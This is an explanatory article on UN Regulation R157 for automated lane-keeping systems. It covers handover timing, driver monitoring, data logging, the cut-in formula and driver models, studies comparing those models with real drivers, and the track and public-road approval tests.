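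A wet road eliminates that reserve. If the tyres allow only 3 m/s², a car with a range of 150 metres cannot stop within that distance from 130 km/h and would have to slow to about 100 km/h. R157 requires the system to make such adjustments by itself, and the technical service must approve how it does so. The technical service also checks the maker's declared range on the track.

A car at 130 km/h covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds, and one at 60 km/h covers 46 metres in 2.8 seconds, but the driver gets at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. The car therefore has to stop for or avoid an obstacle that first appears at the limit of its sensors without the driver's help. The driver serves as a fallback only for situations that develop more slowly, such as an approaching motorway exit, worsening weather or a failing component.

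### The handover, second by second

The timing of a transition demand depends on its cause. The system must issue the demand for an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, early enough that the car can stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. It must issue the demand for unforeseeable events, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or bad weather, as soon as it detects them. It must also issue one immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation.

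The system keeps driving throughout the handover. This table gives the distances for a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², although the car may slow down earlier.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both; built-in screens stop showing films and the like | 0 m | 0 m |
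| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates and must include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the minimum risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 s (60 km/h) or 19 s (130 km/h) | The car comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

For a planned event at 130 km/h, the demand must therefore come at least half a kilometre ahead, and further ahead if the car is to brake more gently. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may briefly exceed this limit, for example to jolt the driver awake, or when a severe failure makes harder braking unavoidable.

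R157 sets no latest time for the manoeuvre to begin. A maker could let the warnings run for 15 or 20 seconds, as long as the system can keep driving safely. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as loss of the power supply or the brakes, the manoeuvre may start immediately, without the ten-second wait. The car then no longer has to meet every requirement of the regulation, but it must still aim for a safe transfer to the driver. Experiments with drivers can test whether ten seconds is enough for someone who has been reading or watching a film.

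The rule on screens covers only the car's own displays, so when the car signals the driver to take over, a film on the central screen stops but one on the driver's phone keeps playing.

The rules for taking over guard against leaving the car with nobody steering. Unless the driver uses the off switch, they must hold the steering wheel while steering, braking or accelerating. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. If the driver only presses the brake, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. The off switch must resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

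Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls its speed, because the driver might mistake that mode for automated driving. Emergency braking stays available.

If nobody takes over, a car that can change lanes may do so during the minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a safer place. It normally has to wait three seconds before starting the lane change. It must signal with its indicator, and the hazard lights pause until it has finished. The rules are slightly more lenient than for ordinary overtaking. The car should aim not to make a vehicle behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and a half-second gap between them is enough if the car is moving towards the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

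At the end the system switches itself off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car must not drive away without manual input. The driver must restart the car before using the system again.

### Checking that the driver could respond

A transition demand is useless if the driver's seat is empty or the driver is unconscious. The car must therefore issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also check continually that the driver is "available", a weaker condition than being attentive. An available driver may be reading instead of watching the road, as long as he or she is awake enough to respond.

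The system needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available to take over. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious head or body movement, and an input to a control that only the driver can reach. The maker chooses the signs and must justify the choice with documents. If the system detects fewer than two, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver has still not reacted after 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

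If a driver passes out just after giving the second sign, the system may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 seconds and then run a transition demand for ten seconds before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, the car travels 917 metres at 60 km/h and almost two kilometres at 130 km/h. Braking adds another four to nine seconds. The total could be longer, since the last step has no upper limit, or shorter, since a maker may have the system react sooner.

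A car can therefore carry an unconscious driver along a motorway at full speed for 55 seconds and still comply with R157. Whether that is dangerous depends on the system, which drives exactly as it would with an alert driver. If it meets roadworks it cannot handle 20 seconds into that period, it issues a transition demand as soon as it detects them, without waiting for the driver monitoring to finish, and the minimum risk manoeuvre can follow ten seconds later. The delay does the most harm to the driver, who may need an ambulance.

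A driver who has just dozed off can still count as available when a demand arrives, because the two signs may both be up to 30 seconds old. R157 relies on the escalating warning to wake the driver, and on the minimum risk manoeuvre if the warning fails.

### What the recorder keeps

R157 requires a data storage system so that police and insurers can find out after a crash whether the driver or ALKS was in control. ALKS cannot start unless the storage system is working. The storage system logs each time ALKS switches on or off, each transition demand and each minimum risk manoeuvre, along with emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and collisions that the car detects. It must also log the reason for each switch-off and transition demand, such as a planned event, a missing driver or a turn of the steering wheel. The 01 series of amendments adds lane changes to the log.

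Each entry records the date, the time and the software version. The time need only be accurate to within a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. Entries with the same time must show the order in which they occurred. If a driver grabbed the wheel just before an impact, an investigator could therefore establish which came first, though perhaps not how much time passed between them.

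The data must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN crash tests, and anyone with the right equipment must be able to read them through the car's standard diagnostic port. National law determines who may do so. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. R157 sets no minimum capacity, but according to a footnote, the working party was considering 2,500 entries, which one country's study had equated with about six months of use.

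The listed entries don't include what the sensors detected or why the software did or did not brake. The log can show that the system was in control when the car hit something, but an investigator will need other data from the maker to find out why it did. Some of that data may come from the event data recorder, a separate device that stores technical data from the seconds around a crash. Under the 01 series, if a car has a recorder that meets the UN regulation on such devices, an investigator must be able to retrieve the last 30 seconds of log entries together with the recorder's data.

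## Calculating which collisions a careful driver would avoid

R157 forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and requires it to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. A crash in the recorder's log therefore does not by itself prove a breach. Whether a collision was preventable is largely a matter of calculation, using a simulated "competent and careful human driver" described in an annex. If that driver would have avoided the collision in the same situation, the car must avoid it too.

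Regulators calculate which collisions a careful driver would avoid because driving statistics would take far too long to collect. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 100 test cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. A software change could mean starting again. The team works at the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), which supplied one of the two driver models now in R157.

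The annex covers cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In R157's simulations, which go up to 60 km/h, the careful driver avoids every collision in the braking and cut-out cases. That driver starts two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a longer gap than R157 requires of the automated car. Mattas and colleagues found that at higher speeds a few cut-outs end in a crash whichever driver model is used, because nobody can react to the hidden obstacle before the vehicle in front starts to move aside.

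At low speed, then, cut-ins are the scenario where some collisions are preventable and others are not. R157 has a separate formula for cut-ins in its main text.

### The cut-in formula

The system must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. The first term comes from the same braking calculation as for the emergency-braking tests, here at 6 m/s² until the car no longer gains on the other vehicle. The 0.35 seconds cover perception and the time the brakes need to build up force.

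Suppose the automated car is driving at 60 km/h and another car moves in front of it at 30 km/h. The closing speed is 8.33 m/s, so the threshold is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres. If the gap is 9 metres, a collision is a breach of the regulation. If it is 8 metres, the regulation does not require the car to avoid the collision, though the system must still do what it can to reduce the risk. The threshold depends only on the closing speed, so it is also 8.7 metres for a car at 130 km/h when another cuts in at 100 km/h. With a closing speed of 50 km/h, it rises to 20.9 metres.

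The formula uses the gap at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. It applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by that moment. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move about 1.1 metres sideways to reach that point. At a steady 1.6 m/s it gets there in 0.69 seconds, so the formula imposes no duty, however large the gap, and only the general ban on preventable collisions applies.

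### Model 1: a driver who reacts

The first driver model, which R157 calls "performance model 1", simulates a person who notices a cut-in, moves a foot to the brake and brakes hard, but never steers. The next table shows how this driver responds in the same example, with a closing speed of 30 km/h.

| Phase | Duration (s) | Gap used up (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 | 6.3 |
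| Braking builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Steady braking until the speeds match | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 2.55 | 16.5 |

The simulated driver therefore needs 16.5 metres, almost twice the 8.7 metres in the formula, but the two distances are measured from different moments. The driver's distance is measured from the moment the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars commonly wander by that much without changing lanes. The other car is then still entirely in its own lane, and has to move about another 0.73 metres before its tyre reaches the line at which the formula's distance is measured.

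At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, this takes 0.73 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 6 metres, from 16.5 to 10.5. For a cut-in at that speed, the formula is about two metres stricter than model 1. If the other car drifts over at 0.5 m/s, model 1 is stricter, because the simulated driver is already braking when the tyre reaches the line and can avoid a collision even if only 4.5 metres remain at that point.

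Model 1 has the further condition that the driver does not brake while the time to collision is above two seconds, a distance of 16.7 metres in this example. The model represents a person with quick reactions who does nothing until the situation is an emergency.

### Model 2: a driver who anticipates

The JRC's fuzzy safety model, "performance model 2", simulates a driver who starts slowing down early. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a degree between 0 and 1, and in this model the degree of danger determines how hard the driver brakes.

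The model first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had driven past it. If not, the driver keeps going, because braking could cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Mattas and colleagues saw this in simulations of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye. In some close cut-ins, the RSS car slowed down and crashed, while cars using the other models held their speed and passed safely.

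If the lateral check finds a risk, the model calculates two measures. The proactive measure compares the gap with the distance the driver would need if the other car suddenly braked to a standstill. With *u* for the speed of the automated car and *w* for that of the other, both in m/s, the gap is safe above

0.75*u* + *u*² / (2 × 4) − *w*² / (2 × 7) + 2 metres

and unsafe below

0.75*u* + *u*² / (2 × 6) − *w*² / (2 × 7).

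The 0.75 seconds is the reaction time. The safe distance assumes comfortable braking at 4 m/s², and the unsafe distance assumes braking at the model's maximum of 6 m/s². Both assume that the other car brakes at 7 m/s². In the example, the two distances are 44.3 and 30.7 metres. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the margin counts twice, because the model deducts a further 2 metres from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances. Braking therefore starts at a gap of about 46 metres.

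The critical measure indicates whether a collision is imminent if the other car keeps its speed. It uses the closing speed *v* in the same way, but the safe distance is 0.75*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4), or 14.9 metres, and the unsafe distance is 0.75*v* + *v*² / (2 × 6), or 12.0 metres. Together the measures produce the following response while the automated car is still travelling at 60 km/h.

| Gap to the slower car (m) | Braking that model 2 requests (m/s²) |
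|---|---|
| More than 46 | None |
| 46 to 33 | Rising from 0 to 4 |
| 33 to 15 | 4 |
| 15 to 12 | Rising from 4 to 6 |
| Less than 12 | 6 |

At 46 metres the time to collision is five and a half seconds. Model 1 would not brake until it fell to two seconds. Model 2 brakes earlier because it allows for what the other car might do next, and more gently because it has more road left to lose the same speed. When a car swerves in at close range, there is no time to anticipate, and Model 2's lower maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² puts it at a disadvantage.

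### Where the models came from

Japan proposed model 1. *Safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, 2020), a set of JRC slides, dates the Japanese draft to February 2020. The slides label the cut-in formula "DE", presumably for Germany, and describe it as practically equivalent to the Japanese model, though the Japanese model counted slightly fewer collisions as preventable.

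The JRC liked the transparency of the Japanese proposal but objected that nobody had properly validated it and that it would be hard to extend to more complex traffic. It also objected that the proposal's attentive driver might not be representative and that the proposal ignored what modern technology adds. The JRC proposed a technology-based model that would start from physics and the abilities of the vehicle, as RSS does. A collision would count as unpreventable only if both this model and the human model failed to avoid it. Once the first automated cars were on sale, the technology-based model could replace the human one. The industry wanted to compare overall accident rates instead.

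The 01 series of amendments to R157 instead added the JRC's own fuzzy model as a second driver model. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes the fuzzy model as building on RSS. The KBA approved the Mercedes-Benz system under a version of R157 that contained only the formula and model 1.

The 01 series has no rule for cases where the models disagree. According to the United Nations text, "guidance can be taken" from both. The wording on parameter values is firmer, with "should" for model 1 and "shall" for model 2. A manufacturer could cite whichever model treats a given collision as unpreventable, although the authority need not accept the argument. The choice of model also affects testing, because authorities use the models to pick test cases.

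### Comparing the models with real drivers

A model used as a benchmark for human skill should at least avoid the collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. Mattas and colleagues tested this with highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. They took the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less, and had each model control the car behind. The recordings contain no accidents, so the human driver had avoided a collision in every case.

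A car that reacted only as the formula assumes crashed in 14 of them and model 1 crashed in nine, while the fuzzy model and RSS crashed in none. In the cases where the formula or model 1 failed, the real drivers had seen the cut-in coming, slowed down beforehand and never braked harder than 3 m/s².

The JRC was testing its own model here, on everyday traffic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used more dangerous events from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in instrumented cars. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes caused by cut-ins, removed the driver's braking so that the car continued at constant speed, and let each model control the car. With no reaction from a driver or model, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

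Model 1 crashed in three of those 24, and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. In the 34 events in which the model reacted, it did so a median of half a second later than the real driver. Olleja and colleagues see its main defect as the fixed delays it goes through however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model avoided every crash and braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the real driver.

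The sample slightly favors the human drivers because it contains only near-crashes, so they avoided every collision and a model could only match them or do worse. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events from which the sample was drawn were crashes. The team also left out events in which the driver swerved. The drivers were not especially skilled, however. Two thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average, or below it, than to "competent and careful". That makes the result worse for model 1, which is supposed to represent a better driver than these.

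The fuzzy model has the opposite weakness of braking too readily. Mattas and colleagues also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes in which neither car left its lane. The fuzzy model braked in 15,782 of them, or 6.5 per cent, while model 1 braked in three. The fuzzy model brakes so often because its lateral check treats small sideways movements as a risk. In the example above, with two 5-metre cars separated by a gap of 40 metres lengthwise and 1.6 metres sideways, a drift of just over a quarter of a metre per second is enough. Most of this braking was mild, and the JRC's version of the model starts braking earlier than the one in R157 because it sets comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4. But Olleja and colleagues also found that the model braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

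A third comparison complicates the ranking. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, also used highD recordings, but they replayed each event with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. The table lists their collision counts beside the other results.

| Test | Cut-in formula | Model 1 | Model 2 (fuzzy) | RSS |
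|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 99 everyday cut-ins (Mattas and colleagues) | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions in 38 near-crashes (Olleja and colleagues) | not tested | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Braking for 243,897 cars that stayed in lane (Mattas and colleagues) | 0 | 3 | 15,782 | 786 |
| Collisions in 3,620 simulated cut-ins (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 349 | 538 | 387 | 266 |
| Collisions in 4,820 simulations of a braking leader (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 2,202 | 1,303 | 15 | 6 |

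The simple formula did better than the fuzzy model in these cut-ins, probably because many of the gaps were too short for anticipation to help, so the formula's shorter reaction time (0.35 seconds, against 0.75 for the fuzzy model) mattered more. Some of the collisions don't reflect braking performance, because the other car drove into the side of the automated one.

The large numbers in the bottom row are less damning than they look. The cut-in formula is not meant for a braking leader. Model 1 is, but in R157 the following car starts two seconds behind the leader, and its driver perceives a risk once the leader brakes harder than 5 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp included any braking above 2 m/s² and much shorter gaps, and their version of model 1 waited for the time to collision to drop below two seconds. These results therefore mostly show how poorly the model performs outside the conditions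 for which Japan designed it.

De Gelder and Op den Camp's main concern was that R157 describes each situation by a few numbers. It describes a cut-in, for instance, by the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and a constant sideways speed, but real drivers speed up or slow down while changing lanes. When the researchers replaced the recorded movements with such simplified ones, some collisions disappeared and others appeared. For situations where the car ahead brakes, the simplified version used in R157 missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded movements. Adding the other car's acceleration improved the match for cut-ins. The researchers recommend that R157 require makers to justify their simplifications, which seems a modest request, as a maker could otherwise pass a simulated test that leaves out the difficult part.

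### Is a human the right yardstick?

The comparison with a human driver is easy to understand and gives makers a target that they can check on a computer. It is also more demanding than it sounds, because the simulated driver never looks at a phone or falls asleep. Ciuffo and colleagues attribute 90 per cent of accidents to human error, so a car that matched an always-attentive person would avoid many of the crashes that people have.

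But a machine can start braking much sooner than the driver in model 1, who takes 1.15 seconds to touch the brake. With the formula's 0.35 seconds and a dry road that allows 9 m/s², a car closing at 30 km/h could avoid a collision from about 7 metres, although the formula requires avoidance only above 8.7. R157 acknowledges that some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards may be preventable for the system, and its general clause on collisions that the car can safely avoid would cover them. That clause sets no number, so a technical service would have little basis for faulting the maker if a car failed to avoid a collision from 8 metres that better braking would have prevented. The JRC's 2020 slides were stricter, saying that an automated system may not be less safe than a human and must also use the available technology.

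In some respects the human standard is the higher one. The drivers in the highD recordings avoided collisions by guessing what another driver was about to do, often seconds before the other car crossed the line. The formula assumes machine-like reactions but no such foresight, and it failed in 14 cases that people had handled with light braking. A standard that combined the formula's reaction time with the fuzzy model's foresight would be stricter than either is now, and there is no obvious reason to exempt a car with sensors pointing in every direction.

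Olleja and colleagues worry about the reverse error. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts a little towards the automated car, drifts no further for a second or two, and then swerves in. The fuzzy model slows at the first drift and avoids the collision, so R157 counts the collision as preventable. A careful person might have ignored the drift and crashed, in which case the benchmark would require more than the human skill it is meant to represent. This is a fair criticism of calling the collision preventable, but a weaker criticism of requiring automated cars to avoid it, since a maker may use any strategy that avoids the same collisions, and a machine with quicker reactions may not need to brake at the first drift. A car that did brake at every drift would annoy its occupants and could surprise the drivers behind.

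"Careful" therefore has at least two meanings in R157. In model 1 it means alert and quick to brake, and in model 2 it means inclined to leave room. Neither model's numbers come from an agreed definition of which drivers count as careful. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources for model 1's values, though the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background on them.

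Researchers are trying to fix the models in several ways. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) addresses model 1's late start by adding a running estimate of whether the other car is changing lanes. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model of human collision avoidance and tests it more strictly. The researchers fitted its parameters to two situations, a rear-end conflict and an oncoming car that strays across the road, then applied the same parameters to a third, a car pulling out at a junction. They compared the results for all three with data from human drivers. Testing on unseen situations would be a reasonable condition for putting any driver model into a regulation.

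Another option is to use recorded human braking instead of a single model driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) calculates how hard a car must brake to avoid a collision in each cut-in and compares this with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. A case counts as high-risk if fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded drivers braked that hard, and as infeasible if none did. A regulator that used this scale would have to state which percentile it means by "careful".

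## Track and public-road tests for lane-keeping approval

The driver models determine which collisions a car must avoid, and a technical service then has to check that a real car avoids them. In the 01 series of R157, Annex 5 contains eight track tests and Annex 6 covers a drive on public motorways. The original text, under which the KBA approved the Mercedes-Benz system, had six of those track tests and a short passage on driving in traffic that set no minimum duration.

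### The eight track tests

An ALKS normally will not activate on a closed track because it works only on motorways and similar roads. The maker may therefore alter the map data or the road-type check for the tests, provided it documents the change and shows that this does not affect the results. Testers may also deliberately create faults to see whether the system detects them and stops the car.

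| Track test | What it must include | In the original text? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | A leader that swerves within the lane, a vehicle close alongside; at least five minutes for systems limited to 60 km/h | Yes |
| Blocked lane | Stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian; partly blocked lane; several obstacles in a row; a bend; a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h | Yes |
| Braking leader | A leader that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more, on straights and bends | Yes |
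| Cut-in | Avoidable and unavoidable cases; vehicles that cut in at steady speed, while accelerating and while braking | Yes |
| Revealed obstacle | A stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, or a blocked lane, hidden until the leader swerves | Yes |
| Field of view | Motorcycles and pedestrians ahead, motorcycles approaching from both sides | Yes, but the 01 series adds wider and rearward tests for cars that change lanes |
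| Lane change | A free gap, a vehicle approaching from behind, one alongside, and one moving into the same gap | No |
| Passable object | A manhole cover or small branch, with and without a leader | No |

In the blocked-lane test, the car must stop in time at every speed up to the maximum the maker declares. The annex's example of several obstacles in a row is a motorcycle in front of a car, presumably because a sensor that detects the car might miss the motorcycle. The test with a crossing pedestrian is compulsory only up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, it is one of the extra scenarios the authority may request, along with traffic lights, wrong-way drivers and police directing traffic. The maker can cover some of these scenarios with a simulation or documents.

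The braking-leader test can be easier than the rule it checks. R157 requires the car to cope with a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but the test requires the car ahead to brake at only 6 m/s². At 60 km/h and the minimum gap of 26.7 metres, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² could wait 1.3 seconds before braking without a collision, compared with 0.9 seconds if the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s². A technical service that wants to check the rule itself has to make the car ahead brake harder than the test's minimum.

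Speed matters most in the test where the car ahead swerves to reveal an obstacle. At 60 km/h, a car following two seconds behind is 33 metres back and can stop in 15 metres on a dry road, braking at 9 m/s². At 130 km/h it is 72 metres back and needs 72 metres to stop, which leaves no time to react if the car ahead swerves at the last moment. Braking alone therefore cannot prevent some of these collisions, although the 01 series also lets the car steer out of its lane.

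For cars that change lanes, the field-of-view test places a motorcycle nine metres to the side, measured from the middle of the car. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, that is about the far edge of the second lane over. A rider there could move into the same gap as the automated car, and one of the lane-change tests covers this situation.

The lane-keeping, blocked-lane and revealed-obstacle tests must also include a motorcycle. The technical service has to use one in the braking-leader and cut-in tests only if a standardised dummy exists that is safe for the purpose, so a car can gain approval without being tested on how it responds when a motorcycle cuts in.

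The passable-object test checks that the car does not brake hard for something it could drive over. The threshold is generous: the car fails only if the system demands a deceleration of more than 5 m/s². A car that braked at 4.9 m/s² for one second because of a small branch would lose almost 18 km/h and still pass. Even so, the test checks for unnecessary braking physically, whereas R152 lets manufacturers address it largely through documents.

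### Who chooses the speeds and gaps

In the Annex 5 tests, the approval authority, or the technical service acting for it, chooses the speeds, gaps, bends and target positions and must record them so that others can repeat the test. The pass criteria come from the requirements in the main text, which apply to any combination of values within the system's declared limits. R152, by contrast, prescribes each test speed and the impact speed it tolerates. Any contact with a stationary obstacle is a failure. When a vehicle cuts in at steady speed, the result depends on the cut-in formula.

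The annex also requires a test with a vehicle that cuts in and brakes, but there is no formula for this case. The authority has to rely on the general ban on preventable collisions and on the driver models.

Free choice of test values makes it harder for a maker to tune a car to a few known test points. It also allows one authority to test more gently than another, although other countries must accept both approvals. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test cases from the highD motorway recordings, describes an earlier attempt to turn the six original tests into files for simulators. That attempt produced 15 test cases with one set of values each, so many other choices would have met the annex equally well. A fixed list would also have a drawback, because de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the best way to describe a scenario in numbers depends on the system under test and on what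 the test is meant to measure. The drafters apparently saw the arrangement as provisional, since it applies "until such time that specific test provisions have been agreed", a phrase that the United Nations kept in the 01 series.

The 01 series does restrict the choice of test cases in one respect. For each type of traffic conflict, the authority must include cases from the "difficult" range and from the "unavoidable" range, if there are any. Under model 1, a cut-in is difficult if braking below 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision, and unavoidable if braking at 7.6 m/s² would not. With a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car needs a gap of 6.9 metres at 5 m/s² and 4.6 metres at 7.6 m/s², leaving aside the time the brakes need to build up force. The difficult range therefore covers little more than two metres of starting gap, and testers must place the other car quite precisely to produce a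 difficult case. Model 2 uses its own measures of danger and can classify the same case differently. When the car ahead brakes, model 1 yields no difficult or unavoidable cases, so the car under test has to pass every test of this type.

A test that ends in a collision can still show whether the system meets the requirement not to "unreasonably switch its control strategy", for instance by ceasing to brake. If a car cuts in 8 metres ahead at a closing speed of 30 km/h, it is just inside the 8.7 metres at which the formula stops requiring avoidance. A system that reacted after 0.35 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would hit it at about 10 km/h, and one that did nothing would hit it at 30 km/h. R152 would set a maximum impact speed for such a case, but Annex 5 leaves the authority to judge whether an impact at, for example, 20 km/h is acceptable. The authority may also accept documents instead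 of a test.

| | R152 (emergency braking) | R157, 01 series (lane keeping) |
|---|---|---|
| Test speeds | Fixed in a table | Chosen by the authority |
| Pass mark | Maximum impact speed for each test speed | The regulation's requirements; usually no contact if the collision is avoidable |
| Number of runs | Two for each combination | Not fixed |
| Failed runs | A fixed share may fail | No allowance |
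| Load | Lightly loaded and fully loaded | One load agreed with the maker, documents for the rest |
| Simulation | May replace up to 70 per cent of car and pedestrian tests | May not replace the physical tests |

R157 has no allowance for failed runs, but this makes it stricter than R152 only if the technical service repeats its tests. If a technical service made 20 runs under Annex 5 and accepted no failures, a system that fails one run in ten at random would pass only 12 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent in the R152 car tests. With five runs, it would pass 59 per cent of the time.

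### What the track tests took from emergency braking

The tests in Annex 5 of R157 use some of the same equipment as emergency-braking tests. Testers may use soft dummies in place of real vehicles, and the dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, as the child does in R152. R152 requires an emergency-braking system to command a deceleration of 5 m/s², and R157 treats a collision as imminent when braking below that rate can no longer prevent it.

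The clearest sign that text in Annex 5 was borrowed from an emergency-braking regulation is a mistaken reference. The annex requires the dummy pedestrian to have human features that suit "the sensor system of the AEBS under test", although the system under test is an ALKS. The paragraph on dummy cars has the same phrase with "ALKS", so somebody evidently corrected one sentence and missed the other. The mistake appears in the original version of the United Nations text and remains in the 01 series. The wording probably came from R152, because the truck regulation of the time had no pedestrian test.

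The drafting records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. United Nations papers include test proposals for ALKS from Germany in July 2019 and from France and Germany that November. In January 2020 the two countries submitted a joint draft of the test annex, and Japan, the JRC and the industry commented on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*. One revision is dated 22 January, the day R152 entered into force.

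Many of the same participants had worked on both R152 and R157. Germany, Japan, the European Commission and the industry associations all appear in the 2018 UN papers on R152. So does BASt, the German road research institute where Seiniger works, with measurements of the last moment a driver can steer around a car or a pedestrian. While the drafters worked on R157, BASt ran driving tests and developed test scenarios for the German transport ministry, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems*.

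However, none of the ALKS test proposals has emergency braking in its title. People who have built one set of tests tend to reuse its dummies and wording, and can do that without modelling one regulation on the other. The differences in pass marks, simulation and choice of speeds suggest that the borrowing was limited to equipment and a scenario or two.

### The drive on public roads

The original text already required a "real-world" test, a drive in traffic that the technical service conducted or witnessed. The service chose the route and the length of the drive. It had to check at least that the system stayed off where it should, obeyed traffic rules, detected and responded to other vehicles, handed control back correctly at a planned and an unplanned event, and let the driver override it. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*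 matched R157's requirements to the evidence for them. It listed this drive as evidence of collision avoidance only to the extent that suitable situations might arise. The other evidence was the document audit and, for stopping behind obstacles, the track test.

United Nations papers show that a WP.29 group on validation methods was discussing track and road tests for ALKS in January 2020. The JRC proposed text for a separate road-test annex in July 2021. United Nations papers from that year show that Germany was still commenting on a draft on 9 December, a week after the KBA approved the Mercedes-Benz system.

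Under the finished Annex 6, a car may take the road test only after it has passed the track tests and the authority has assessed the risk. The original text only recommended that order. The other drivers must be ordinary road users who do not know about the test, so a drive on a closed motorway counts as a track test. The maker must keep visible changes to the car, such as added cameras, to a minimum because they could affect how other drivers behave around it. The authority chooses the route and must include different times of day and light conditions, tight bends and merging traffic.

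| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off | In a town; on an unsuitable stretch of motorway | On a suitable road in the wrong weather or at the wrong time |
| Driver override | By steering wheel, accelerator and brake | |
| Traffic rules | Speed limits, including repeated changes above 60 km/h; other signs; following distance | Solid lane markings |
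| Road events | | Tunnel, end of motorway, roadworks, toll station, closed lane, approaching emergency vehicle, changing weather |
| Other vehicles | Leader that speeds up and slows down; lorry as leader; merging vehicles; vehicles leaving the lane; ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic | Motorcycle as leader; vehicle squeezing into a short gap; ten merges at a lane end in heavy traffic |
| Lane keeping | Bends of different curvature | Vehicle close alongside |
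| The system's own lane changes | With and without other traffic; joining the motorway; merging at a lane end, including five times in heavy traffic | |

Every entry under road events is only recommended, although these include the situations in which the system most often has to hand over to the driver. If the car does not encounter one of them within 16 hours, the maker may submit results from its own tests instead. Annex 6 therefore looks weaker than the original text, which required a planned and an unplanned event. The difference is partly a matter of wording, since another paragraph tells the authority to include situations in which the system approaches its limits, such as a planned or sudden end of the conditions it can handle.

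The public-road test is long enough once the car has met every mandatory scenario and one of two conditions holds. Either the system has driven for at least five hours in heavily congested traffic, plus at least ten hours in free-flowing traffic if it can drive there, or testing has lasted at least 16 hours. Heavy congestion means an average speed of 15 to 55 km/h with frequent braking and accelerating. The 16-hour condition means the authority doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a traffic jam. It counts hours of testing, so the system itself may have driven for less.

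*Public Road Testing in Practice and The New UNR157 ALKS Regulation* (Vass, 2022) describes a trial of the procedure in Hungary by the JRC, a Budapest university and the Dutch vehicle authority. In three days the team drove more than 1,350 kilometres on the M0, M6 and M7 motorways, recorded five hours in traffic jams and ten in free-flowing traffic, and checked 30 types of scenario. The trial suggests that the test hours are practicable. It did not measure how often cars would fail, because its aim was to try out the test conditions and develop guidelines.

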